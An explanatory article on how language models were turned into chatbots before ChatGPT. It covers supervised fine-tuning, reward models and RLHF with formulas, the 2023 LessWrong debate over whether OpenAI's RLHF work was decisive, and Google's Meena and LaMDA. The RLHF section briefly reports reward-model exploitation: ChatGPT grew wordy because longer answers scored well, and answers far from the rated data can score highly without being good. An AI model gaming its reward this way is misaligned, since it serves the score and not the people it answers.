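# Chatbots and instruction-following models built outside OpenAI before ChatGPT

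## How a language model is turned into a chatbot

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The chatbots of the 2020s run on large language models, which are neural networks that take in text and predict, piece by piece, what comes next. OpenAI, a company in San Francisco, released ChatGPT, the best known of them, to the public on 30 November 2022. By then several other groups had built language models that held conversations or followed written instructions: Google, Meta, the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind, the start-up Anthropic, and BigScience, an open collaboration of academic and industry researchers.

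ChatGPT was trained partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it further. OpenAI's researchers had worked on this method since 2017. People disagree about whether usable chatbots would have been built without that research and, if so, how much later. The answer depends partly on technical details, because RLHF is only one of several ways to turn a language model into a chatbot, and most of the others are simpler.

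### Why a base model does not answer

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text. The standard example is GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. It has 175 billion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside the network and the usual measure of a model's size. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts these numbers to raise the probability the model gives to the word that actually came next in a web page or book.

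Nothing in that procedure trains a model to answer a question rather than continue it. OpenAI acknowledged this in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), a blog post about GPT-3's successors. In OpenAI's example, the prompt was "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences," and GPT-3 responded with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old" and similar requests about relativity, the big bang and evolution.

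This is a reasonable prediction, since a line like that could easily appear in a list of exercises. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave the same explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), saying that GPT-3 guesses at a pattern as if the prompt were text on a random webpage.

A base model often already has the ability to answer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) noted in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that GPT-3 answered one test question about a piece of computer code roughly half the time. Further training is therefore less a matter of teaching the model new facts than of making an answer the likely continuation. OpenAI said its own later training "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had. This matters for the dispute because other companies also had large base models.

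### From continuation to answer

The easiest remedy is prompting, which means steering the model with the text that comes before its answer. A user might write out two or three requests, each with a good short reply, and then ask about the moon landing. The most likely continuation is now a reply, though the model itself has not changed. Finding a good prefix takes some skill. Two of the researchers on Ouyang and colleagues' paper competed to write the best one, each spending an hour with GPT-3 to come up with their two best. The winning prefix made GPT-3's answers clearly better, but they were still worse than those of any model OpenAI had trained on its own examples.

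In supervised fine-tuning, developers change the base model by training it further on requests paired with good answers written by people, such as an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old. The objective is still to predict the next word, but the words now belong to answers. After training on thousands of these pairs, the model is likely to answer almost any kind of request without a prefix. In its post on the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) pointed out that this method has a weakness, because the ideal answer depends on what the model has learned, while the example reflects what the human writer knows. Training a model to imitate confident answers about facts it hasn't learned therefore trains it to make things up.

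Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on many tasks at once, each phrased as a written instruction. Developers can build the training set from existing academic datasets, such as translations, summaries and quiz questions, so nobody has to write new example answers. They hope that a model trained on enough varied instructions will also follow ones that weren't in its training data. Google's FLAN and BigScience's T0 were both trained this way. Ouyang and colleagues found that GPT-3 did slightly worse on their customers' requests after training on FLAN's or T0's data than after training on demonstrations written for the purpose.

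Reranking adds a second model to score the language model's responses and leaves the language model itself unchanged. The system generates, say, sixteen responses to the moon-landing prompt, scores each one and shows the user only the one with the highest score. The user sees a proper explanation only if the sixteen include one and the scorer picks it, so reranking can't help when all sixteen are lists of further exercises. Generating each reply also takes sixteen times as much computing, before any scoring.

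### Scoring answers with a reward model

The scorer in reranking can be a reward model, which developers train on human judgements to score the quality of answers. When those judgements are comparisons between answers, it is also called a preference model. Comparisons are popular because most people find it far easier to say which of two answers is better than to give either one a mark out of a hundred.

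Turning comparisons into scores takes one formula. Ouyang and colleagues showed each labeler (the contractors who judged the answers) between four and nine answers to the same prompt, asked for a ranking, and split the ranking into pairs. They then trained the reward model to make this quantity small:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(a,\,b)} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,a) - r_\theta(x,b)\big)$$

- $x$ is the prompt, and $(a, b)$ is one pair from the labeler's ranking, with $a$ the preferred answer and $b$ the one that lost.
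- $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the score that the reward model gives to answer $y$, and $\theta$ stands for the reward model's parameters.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.
- $N$ is the number of pairs in the ranking: six for four answers, thirty-six for nine.
- $\sum$ adds up the pairs of one ranking, and training lowers the average of $L$ over all the rankings.

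The difference between two scores thus determines the predicted chance that a person prefers one answer to the other, much as the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings determines the predicted chance of a win. Suppose a labeler prefers the explanation of the moon landing to the list of exercises. If the reward model scores them equally, the predicted chance is one half and the loss is 0.69. If it scores the explanation two points higher, the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores the list two points higher, the loss rises to 2.13, and training raises the explanation's score relative to the list's.

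Reward models predict people's preferences imperfectly. The ones that Ouyang and colleagues tested predicted the choices of the labelers who produced their training data about 72% of the time, and those of other labelers about 70% of the time. Labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the reward models predicted a labeler's choices roughly as well as another labeler would have.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

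RLHF trains the language model itself to give answers that the reward model scores highly. It usually starts with a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning. The model writes an answer to a prompt, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm (OpenAI used proximal policy optimization, or PPO) then adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. After many thousands of prompts, the model immediately gives the kind of answer that reranking would have had to search for. OpenAI's model gave a plain answer to the moon-landing prompt after this training, saying that people went to the moon, took pictures and sent them back for everyone to see.

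The full objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, is:

$$\text{objective}(\phi) = E_{(x,y)\sim D_{\pi_\phi^{RL}}}\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi^{RL}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, E_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log \pi_\phi^{RL}(x)\right]$$

- $\pi_\phi^{RL}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\phi$ stands for its parameters.
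- $\pi^{SFT}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model, which stays frozen, gives to the same answer.
- $E$ means an average, and $D_{\pi_\phi^{RL}}$ means that the prompts come from a fixed collection and the answers from the model in training.
- $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the reward model's score, with $\theta$ now fixed.
- $\beta$ sets how heavily drift from the starting model counts against an answer.
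- $D_{\text{pretrain}}$ is the ordinary text on which the base model trained. In the last term $x$ is a piece of that text, and $\gamma$ sets how much weight the term gets.

The middle term penalizes drift from the starting model. If training has made an answer ten times as likely as it was at the start, its score drops by $2.3\beta$. The average of the logarithm over the model's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

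Training penalises drift even when scores are rising, because the reward model's scores are reliable only for answers like the ones people compared. Far from those, an answer can score highly without being good. OpenAI reported a mild case of this in ChatGPT, which was often too wordy, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough. Without the penalty, a model could give the six-year-old a long essay on Apollo 11.

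The last term is there because RLHF made GPT-3 worse at some academic tests. Ouyang and colleagues found that mixing ordinary text into the training reversed most of the decline.

### OpenAI's work from 2017 to ChatGPT

OpenAI's line of research began with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained software agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip in each pair. A reward model learned to predict their choices while the agent learned to score well on that model. About an hour of human attention was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which it is hard to write a scoring rule by hand. The method was attractive for language because nobody can write a scoring rule for a good explanation of the moon landing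 either.

Getting the method to work on text took two years. Paul Christiano recalled in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that a prototype from mid-2017, which used an older type of language model, did not look good enough to scale up. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reported the first full result, on summarizing text and on continuing text in a given style. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, using the sequence that became standard: supervised fine-tuning, then comparisons, a reward model and PPO. Human judges preferred the resulting summaries to the reference summaries 61% of the time, according to *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022). In Christiano's judgement, the method by then seemed ready for use in products.

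OpenAI announced InstructGPT in January 2022. To train it, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and took most of the prompts from people trying out an earlier version through OpenAI's API, the interface customers use to send text to its models. The contractors first wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked the models' answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used these rankings to train a reward model. Finally, the researchers used PPO to tune the model against that reward model on 31,000 prompts, with no further human labels.

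Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was given its prefix. Labelers who had produced none of the training data showed much the same preference. These figures compare the full training process with the base model alone, so they don't measure what reinforcement learning adds, and supervised fine-tuning alone accounted for part of the gain.

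The supervised and reinforcement-learning stages of the largest model together took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. Any company with enough computing to train a base model of that size therefore had enough to run RLHF on it, so the remaining possible obstacles were know-how, human data and motivation.

OpenAI did not always train the models it sold by the methods it had published. In a footnote to its January post, it mentioned that the models on its API came from a "slightly different training method". OpenAI trained its 2022 model text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model answers that labelers had rated 7 out of 7, according to a correction titled *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. Outsiders had mistakenly believed that the model was trained with RLHF. Its successor, text-davinci-003, from November 2022, did go through RLHF.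 OpenAI's documentation, in the copy titled *OpenAI models overview GPT 3 vs 4* (2023), describes the two models as having "similar capabilities".

ChatGPT followed within days. OpenAI started from a model in its GPT-3.5 series that had finished training in early 2022, and used InstructGPT's methods with different data. Human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, converted into dialogue, then collected rankings of alternative replies and ran several rounds of PPO. It released the result free as a "research preview". VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warning on the day of release that it was an early demo with many limitations.

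### What counts as a usable chatbot

In this dispute, a usable chatbot is a system that handles varied requests over several turns and produces bad outputs rarely enough for a company to open it to the public. This requires conversation, instruction-following and safety, and a system can have any one of these without the others.

In a conversation, the system has to connect each new message with earlier ones. After the moon-landing answer, a parent might type "now make it rhyme", and the system has to recognize that "it" means its previous reply. A model trained on single requests gets little practice at this, and only about 8% of the prompts in Ouyang and colleagues' sample were chat. A program can also keep up small talk and still be useless at explaining anything.

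Safety can conflict with instruction-following. When the prompt explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's because it followed instructions better. In a separate test with prompts likely to draw out toxic text, the supervised model was the least toxic of those Ouyang and colleagues tested, but labelers liked its answers least.

Companies differed on when a chatbot's failures were rare enough for release. DeepMind decided on safety grounds not to release Sparrow, a chatbot also trained with human feedback, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. OpenAI released ChatGPT with a filter for unsafe content, while admitting that it sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". A release date is therefore evidence about a company's caution as well as its training methods, which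 matters when reading the last column below.

| Date | System | Developer | Size (parameters) | Training method | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | LaMDA | Google | 137 billion | Supervised fine-tuning, plus filtering and reranking | Google staff; small groups of outside testers from August 2022 |
| September 2021 | FLAN | Google | 137 billion | Instruction tuning | Google researchers |
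| October 2021 | T0 | BigScience | 11 billion | Instruction tuning | Anyone able to download and run it |
| January 2022 | InstructGPT | OpenAI | 1.3, 6 and 175 billion | Supervised fine-tuning, then RLHF | API customers, in versions with slightly different training |
| March 2022 | text-davinci-002 | OpenAI | Undisclosed | Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and top-rated answers | API customers |
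| April 2022 | Anthropic's assistant | Anthropic | Up to 52 billion | RLHF | Anthropic staff and paid raters |
| August 2022 | BlenderBot 3 | Meta | 3, 30 and 175 billion | Supervised fine-tuning | The public in the United States |
| September 2022 | Sparrow | DeepMind | 70 billion | RLHF, plus reranking | Participants in DeepMind's studies |
| November 2022 | text-davinci-003 | OpenAI | Undisclosed | RLHF | API customers |
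| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | OpenAI | Undisclosed | Supervised fine-tuning on conversations, then RLHF | The public, free of charge |

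## The main views on whether chatbots were coming anyway

The most detailed argument on this question took place in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, in the LessWrong comments on Paul Christiano's essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until he left at the start of 2021, and he wrote the essay to defend that work. He had taken it up as safety research because he expected that people would have to train advanced AI systems on human evaluations of their behavior, and he wanted a working basic version before trying anything harder. Critics said that the basic version had hastened the arrival of dangerous systems by making AI products more useful and profitable.

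That criticism is weak if the products were about to appear anyway. The argument is therefore about what would have happened without OpenAI's research on RLHF. Some people think usable chatbots were coming regardless, others think RLHF was decisive, and others think the chat interface and the free release mattered more than any training method.

### The case that chatbots were coming anyway

Christiano argued that in 2022 RLHF made little difference to what an AI product could earn. In his view, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, which he called imitation learning, worked nearly as well, and cruder fixes could deal with many of the obvious problems that remained. His evidence was two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, which had only supervised fine-tuning, and text-davinci-003, which had RLHF. The side-by-side comparisons he had seen showed a real but modest improvement. He thought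 ChatGPT would have had much the same effect on the world if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations.

ChatGPT was clearly better than earlier chatbots, and Christiano attributed this mostly to its base model. He thought earlier chatbots failed because their base models were far weaker than GPT-3.5. If he is right, any company with a strong enough base model needs little more work to make a chatbot, and several companies were already training large base models for their own reasons.

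He also thought that others were bound to take up RLHF once it became commercially valuable. A small improvement in answers is worth much more in a model that millions of people use than in a weak one, so more developers would try for it. The work would also get easier, because later models might predict people's judgments well enough that developers would need few new ones. Christiano said that his team was doing RLHF before it was a big deal commercially, and that otherwise someone would have done it later, when it mattered. He thought a world without RLHF would most likely be one where cruder methods worked just as well.

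Christiano's main example was John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning and had led the development of PPO. He moved to language models after GPT-3 succeeded, and Christiano thought Schulman would "pretty obviously do this or something else equally good" without any earlier work on RLHF. Schulman co-founded OpenAI, so the example is evidence of what OpenAI would have done without Christiano, but only weak evidence about Google or Meta.

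Christiano's own history of the work also contains some evidence against his view. He wrote that before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought training AI on expensive human evaluations was impractical. That belief might have lasted for some time without OpenAI's demonstration.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. In an online talk in mid-January 2023, Cade Metz of the New York Times asked him whether the public would ever link Meta's laboratory with breakthroughs as it did OpenAI. ZDNet, a technology news site, reported his answer in *ChatGPT is 'not particularly innovative,' and 'nothing revolutionary'* (2023). LeCun said that Google, Meta and "half a dozen startups" had very similar technology. He noted that Google had introduced the transformer, the type of neural network that ChatGPT runs on, in 2017, that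 Yoshua Bengio had built the first neural language model about twenty years before the talk, and that he himself had long advocated training on raw text.

LeCun described OpenAI's work as good engineering. He compared ChatGPT to the self-driving car that won a 2005 race organized by the US defense research agency DARPA, which worked but contained little new science. A few days later he wrote on Twitter that he was criticizing the public's belief that OpenAI was far ahead of everyone else, not OpenAI itself. LeCun worked for a competitor, but Carpenter (2023) reported in the Fortune column *Meta's A.I. chief says ChatGPT's tech is 'not particularly innovative'* that AI researchers generally agreed with the substance of his remarks.

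LeCun was only half right about who pioneered RLHF. ZDNet reports that he credited DeepMind, not OpenAI, but researchers from both laboratories wrote the 2017 paper on Atari games and simulated robots. DeepMind therefore knew the method from the beginning, which supports his broader point a little, but this doesn't show that anyone would have applied it to chatbots without OpenAI's later work on text.

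### The case that RLHF was decisive

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, answered Christiano in the comments. He doubted that RLHF was commercially unimportant, because ChatGPT had just succeeded and he considered RLHF "approximately the only difference" between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact.

The claim that RLHF was the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT is wrong if taken literally. Christiano replied that GPT-3.5 was considerably more capable than GPT-3, and another commenter pointed out that text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 both ran on a newer base model. ChatGPT therefore differed from GPT-3 in its base model, supervised training on conversations, interface and RLHF, and a simple comparison of the two can't separate their effects.

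Habryka's argument about control doesn't depend on that comparison. He said the biggest problem with earlier chatbots was that they said controversial things and companies could not easily stop them. RLHF lets developers train for a wider range of goals than supervised fine-tuning does. He thought good example conversations would have been much harder to produce and would have given less control over the result.

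How the two methods work gives some support to this. Suppose a chatbot occasionally tells the parent of the six-year-old that the moon landing was faked. With supervised fine-tuning, the developers can add more correct explanations to make such explanations more likely, but the model never trains on its own bad answer as something to avoid. With RLHF, the model writes the bad answer during training, the reward model gives it a low score, and the model is trained to avoid it.

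RLHF could matter a great deal even if it hardly changes typical answers. One commenter under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* guessed, calling the guess fairly uninformed, that RLHF improved good answers only a little and did more to prevent bad ones. The commenter suggested that companies decide whether to launch a product largely on how well it avoids bad answers. As a hypothetical example, if one model gives a scandalous answer once in a thousand messages and another once in a hundred thousand, a person comparing ten answers from each will probably see no difference. At ten million messages a day, the first model produces ten thousand scandalous answers and the second a hundred.

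Another commenter made a related criticism of Christiano's evidence, arguing that scores on ordinary test questions, where text-davinci-003 did only slightly better than text-davinci-002, show little about how a chatbot behaves when hostile users try to make it misbehave. Habryka later offered Bing's chatbot as an example, though nobody in the discussion knew for certain how Microsoft had trained it.

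OpenAI's account supports Habryka's view. In its post announcing ChatGPT, OpenAI credited RLHF with "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs". The post gives no figures for supervised fine-tuning alone, so it doesn't show how much of the reduction came from reinforcement learning.

Christiano replied that OpenAI had surely used supervised data for ChatGPT too, and that example answers give developers finer control over a model's behavior than RLHF does. "It's just that supervised fine-tuning is worse," he added, conceding that RLHF gives better results but not that it gives more control. He also repeated that earlier chatbots had failed because their base models were weak. LeCun was dismissive of RLHF for another reason. In a tweet of 22 January 2023, reproduced by the technology news site Digital Trends, he wrote that RLHF only reduces the most frequent mistakes and leaves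 the underlying problem in place. Habryka could accept this and keep his view, because a company can release a chatbot that still makes things up if it embarrasses the company rarely enough.

Habryka also argued that if RLHF was bound to come, other laboratories should have built it, yet no laboratory focused on capabilities had done so apart from Anthropic. He did not count Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He would change his mind if there were an RLHF team at an organization with no such connection to Christiano's work.

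His count omits DeepMind, which had published Sparrow in September 2022. It is debatable whether DeepMind passes his test, because Geoffrey Irving, who led OpenAI's first team on RLHF for language models, had moved there. Christiano mentions the move in his account of the work.

Habryka also wrote that a year and a half passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, but OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020, two and a half years before ChatGPT. The longer gap strengthens his argument in one respect, because competitors had more time to act on GPT-3's results, though they first had to build comparable base models. His figure is about right for how long Google had a large conversational model and no public product before ChatGPT, since it announced LaMDA in May 2021.

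Finally, Habryka pointed to a failed prediction. He said that for two years before ChatGPT, he had argued that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling language models. People who disagreed told him that if this were true, the developers who cared most about products would already be working on it. Habryka recalled Christiano making roughly this argument, though he said he might be misremembering. If he remembers correctly, ChatGPT's success counts against that reasoning, at least for anyone who thinks RLHF contributed much to it. Christiano replied that he had always expected RLHF to come eventually, and that doing it early was valuable because it let researchers start on the next problem.

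### The case for the interface and the release

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, disagreed with Habryka on different grounds. She thought ChatGPT caused more excitement than earlier models mainly because it had a convenient chat interface and was free. She guessed that a random journalist or investor would find an RLHF model about as impressive as one that relied on imitation and clever prompting.

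The best evidence for this view is the history of OpenAI's API. Text-davinci-002 followed written instructions and had been available since March 2022, but it attracted much less attention than ChatGPT later did. People could try it in OpenAI's Playground, a web page with a text box and settings meant for developers. One commenter in the same discussion argued that, apart from the chat format, most of the improvement since GPT-3 was already present in the models available that spring, and therefore attributed the later excitement to the free and convenient interface. Another, who had used the API most days for about a year, saw a jump in quality from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002, but a much less clear one from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003.

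Matthew Barnett, replying to Cotra, described a different experience. He had run several small Turing tests on text-davinci-002, in which a person tries to tell the program from a human, and found its conversation unimpressive. When he tried ChatGPT on the day it came out, he quickly felt that it was better at dialogue, though he admitted that he might have prompted the older model badly. Someone else thought the two interfaces were about equally convenient for a practiced user, but that ChatGPT could keep track of more of a conversation. This might have nothing to do with RLHF and could come from a longer context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once.

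These impressions come from people who experimented with language models for fun or for work, so they are limited evidence about the interface. Those people already knew how to get an answer from the Playground, and a chat window helped them much less than it helped the hundreds of millions who had never opened it. None of that larger group took part in the discussion.

Carpenter also argued that packaging mattered, provided the model was reliable enough. He wrote that ChatGPT and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 caught on because they appealed to people's imagination and had reached a certain level of reliability. He contrasted them with two models from Meta. BlenderBot 3 got bad press for answers that were sometimes incoherent, offensive or conspiratorial. Meta took down the public demo of Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days that autumn.

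BlenderBot 3 is evidence against the view that a chat interface was enough to make a chatbot popular. It was free, had a chat window, and was open to anyone in the United States almost four months before ChatGPT. Text-davinci-002 gave better answers but had no chat window. Neither became popular, which suggests that a popular chatbot needed both good answers and a chat window. It remains an open question whether supervised fine-tuning on conversations would have made text-davinci-002 good enough.

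Cotra's claim is also about popularity, and a usable chatbot can exist without being popular. If she is right that a model without RLHF would have impressed people equally, then the technology was ready by the spring of 2022 and some company only had to release it to the public. OpenAI did, but it isn't obvious that another company would have. LeCun gave a reason why larger companies hadn't, saying in ZDNet's report that Google and Meta "both have a lot to lose by putting out systems that make ..."

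### Where the views overlap

The participants agreed on more than their tone suggests. Christiano's list of what set ChatGPT apart began with OpenAI having trained it to talk directly to users, followed by how easy it was to access. He wrote that people hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3, and that ChatGPT showed them all at once. He expected public perception to catch up by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. Habryka estimated that RLHF accounted for at least half of ChatGPT's impact, so the interface and the base model could also have contributed. LeCun praised the engineering and openly explained why his own employer had been cautious.

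Part of the apparent conflict comes from assuming that shares of credit must add up to a fixed total. Christiano complained that if Habryka gave RLHF so much credit, and others gave as much to Google's leadership, Microsoft's investment and other factors, the total would far exceed 100%. One commenter answered with the example of two founders, neither of whom would have started their company alone. The company's whole value depends on each of them, so their separate effects add up to twice that value. The same could be true of RLHF and a free chat window. If ChatGPT needed both, Habryka and Cotra are each right about what would have happened without the factor they emphasize.

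Some of the disagreement is also over the definition of RLHF, with commenters arguing about whether it includes text-davinci-002's training on highly rated answers. If it does, the comparison Christiano relied on is between two kinds of RLHF and is weak evidence about a world without any. Text-davinci-002 falls outside a narrower definition that covers only training against a reward model, but its developers had learned to collect and use human ratings during OpenAI's RLHF research. A company without that experience might not have thought to train a model this way.

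The participants disagreed about timing and how much it mattered, but none claimed that chatbots would never have come without OpenAI's research. Christiano thought a short acceleration did little harm. Conjecture, an AI safety start-up, argued against this attitude in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. It wrote that even if something like RLHF was coming eventually, progress in a new field often grows exponentially at first, so a small early step can have large effects later. This only follows if the early step speeds up the later ones. If progress in chatbots depended mainly on the base models, which companies were enlarging anyway, then getting RLHF a few months sooner would have brought the first good chatbot forward but changed little afterward.

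### The questions that divide the views

Four questions account for most of what remains in dispute:

1. **Does supervised training suffice?** Christiano thinks a chatbot trained only on good example conversations would have done nearly as well as ChatGPT. Habryka thinks it would have produced too many embarrassing answers to be a viable product. The relevant evidence is how often such systems failed in public or under deliberate attack, and comparisons of typical answers can't supply it.
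2. **Would others have developed RLHF?** This matters most if supervised training falls short. DeepMind and Anthropic both trained chatbots with RLHF before ChatGPT came out, but both had hired people from OpenAI's RLHF work, so the question is how much those people and OpenAI's publications contributed.
3. **Would anyone else have released a chatbot?** A company can have a working system and keep it inside the building. Fear of bad publicity, worries about safety and the lack of a product to sell would each have held a company back for a different length of time, and better training would have removed only some of these obstacles.
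4. **How much time was at stake?** Someone can believe that RLHF was necessary and still think that its absence would have cost only a few months, if another laboratory was close behind. Guesses in the exchange ran to weeks for the effect on AI progress as a whole, which is a different quantity from the delay to the first usable chatbot.

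## Google's LaMDA, trained without reinforcement learning

Google announced LaMDA (Language Models for Dialog Applications) in May 2021. Google's researchers started from a base model of about GPT-3's scale and improved it with human ratings but without reinforcement learning, so LaMDA is direct evidence on whether supervised training is enough. They took much of the method from Meena, an earlier and much smaller Google chatbot.

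### Meena

Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, trained Meena, a model with 2.6 billion parameters, on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. They treated each message as a reply and up to seven messages before it as the context, which gave them 867 million examples. They trained Meena only to predict the next piece of text. This was enough to make it chat because the data consisted entirely of conversations, in which the likely continuation of a message is a reply.

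To measure its quality, the researchers asked crowdworkers (people paid for small online tasks) whether each reply made sense in context and, if so, whether it was specific to that context. If someone says "I love tennis", "That's nice" is sensible but not specific, while a remark about Roger Federer is both. The second question was necessary because generic replies can easily score well on the first. A program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" scored 70% for sensibleness, higher than DialoGPT, a neural chatbot from Microsoft.

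The overall score was the average of the two percentages. In free conversation, Meena scored 79%, people 86%, and the best of the older chatbots 56%. Versions of Meena that predicted text better also scored higher, and differences in prediction accounted for about 93% of the variation in the overall score. That fits Paul Christiano's view that a chatbot's quality depends mostly on its base model, at least for small talk.

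Meena also used a simple form of reranking. It generated twenty replies and gave the user the one the model assigned the highest probability, which added about ten points over generating a single reply. A rule that discarded replies repeating an earlier turn added another five. Before the researchers added this rule, about a third of conversations contained repetition, including one in which Meena kept saying it would love to go to Japan.

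### A larger base model

LaMDA's largest base model had 137 billion parameters, about fifty times as many as Meena. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (*LaMDA*, 2022) trained it on 1.56 trillion words, half from dialogue on public forums and the rest mostly from web pages, Wikipedia and programming sites. They chose this mixture to make the model good at conversation and still able to do other tasks, such as writing code. Google's researchers could therefore use the same base model for FLAN, which they trained to follow written instructions.

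Google trained LaMDA on 1,024 of its own AI chips for almost 58 days. Thoppilan and colleagues estimate that this took about 3.6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, slightly more than the 3.1 × 10²³ used to train GPT-3. The amount of computation is only a rough guide to a model's quality, but it shows that Google had the resources to build a base model in GPT-3's class.

### What the crowdworkers rated

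Crowdworkers then held 6,400 conversations with LaMDA, each lasting 14 to 30 turns, on any topic they liked. Other crowdworkers rated LaMDA's replies for sensibleness, specificity and a new quality, interestingness, which covered anything witty, insightful or likely to catch someone's attention. Five people rated each reply, and at least three had to agree that it had a quality for that quality to count. A reply that failed on sensibleness automatically failed on the other two.

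Thoppilan and colleagues report 121,000 turns in this dataset where they describe how they collected it, but 61,000 in their summary table. The larger number works out to about 19 turns per conversation, which fits the required length. The smaller number is about half the larger one, so it may count only LaMDA's turns, but they don't explain the difference.

For safety, the team collected another 8,000 conversations with 48,000 turns. They asked some participants to chat naturally, some to bring up sensitive topics, and some to provoke LaMDA into breaking a list of rules. Three people checked each reply against the rules. A reply counted as safe if, for every rule, at least two people saw no violation. About 86% of replies passed.

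Besides slurs and incitement to violence, the rules excluded medical and financial advice, content promoting alcohol or fireworks, and opinions likely to provoke strong disagreement. A reply could therefore count as unsafe even when it was exactly what the user wanted. In one sample conversation, LaMDA looks up Ford's stock price but repeatedly refuses to say whether the user should buy the stock.

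### Choosing a reply

Thoppilan and colleagues used one model both to write replies and to rate them. Each training example for rating consists of a conversation, a reply, the name of a quality such as "sensible", and a 1 or a 0. Training adjusts the model to predict only that final digit. To rate a new reply, the system adds the word "sensible" after it and reads the probability the model gives to a 1. Each rating takes very little extra computing because the model has already processed the conversation and the reply. Used this way, the model is much like a reward model, except that it was trained on yes-or-no ratings instead of comparisons between answers.

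When a user writes something, LaMDA generates several candidate replies and rates each one. It discards any whose safety rating falls below a threshold and ranks the others by this score:

$$\text{score} = 3\,P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

Here $P(\text{sensible})$ is the model's estimate of the probability that raters would find the reply sensible, and the other two probabilities are defined the same way. The highest possible score is 5. The researchers gave sensibleness three times the weight of either other quality because they found that this worked well. A reply that is 0.1 less likely to be sensible therefore needs a total of 0.3 more from the other two probabilities to get the same score.

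Suppose a user asks LaMDA to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, and the threshold for safety is 0.80. The replies and all the numbers in this example are invented:

| Candidate reply | Safe | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What a great question!" | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| "Astronauts flew to the Moon in a rocket, bounced around and brought home some rocks." | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 3.95 |
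| "They rode a giant firework, and you can build a small one from the fireworks in the garage." | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 4.35 |

The firework reply has the highest score, but its safety rating is below the threshold, so the system discards it before ranking. The explanation about astronauts then ranks above the empty compliment. The compliment gains 0.15 points for being slightly more likely to be sensible, but loses 1.10 on the other two qualities.

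To improve the model's replies, the team also had it rate 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the pre-training data. They then fine-tuned it to reproduce the 800,000 turns it rated as safe, sensible, specific and interesting. This was supervised fine-tuning, with the ratings used only to select examples. Nobody had to write new ones because people had already written the replies on public forums.

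LaMDA's fine-tuning is supervised, so unlike RLHF, it never directly penalizes the model for writing a bad reply. The system depends on a filter to catch the bad replies the model still writes, and a dangerous reply that the filter rates as safe can reach the user.

### Looking things up

A safe, sensible and interesting reply can still be false, so Thoppilan and colleagues added a stage in which LaMDA drafts a reply and then checks it with a search system, a calculator and a translator.

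The model takes the conversation and the draft and produces a line of text. The first word of that line determines where it goes. If the line is for the tools, the rest is a query, and the tools return results. The model then uses the results to write either another query or a corrected reply for the user. A limit on the number of queries, four in the example below, keeps the process from running forever.

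To produce training data, crowdworkers read LaMDA's statements, looked up any claims that needed checking, and rewrote the statements with links to their sources. The researchers fine-tuned the model to imitate about 40,000 of these turns. They also collected 9,000 turns in which people marked the model's own queries and corrections as right or wrong, and used these to train the model to rank its attempts.

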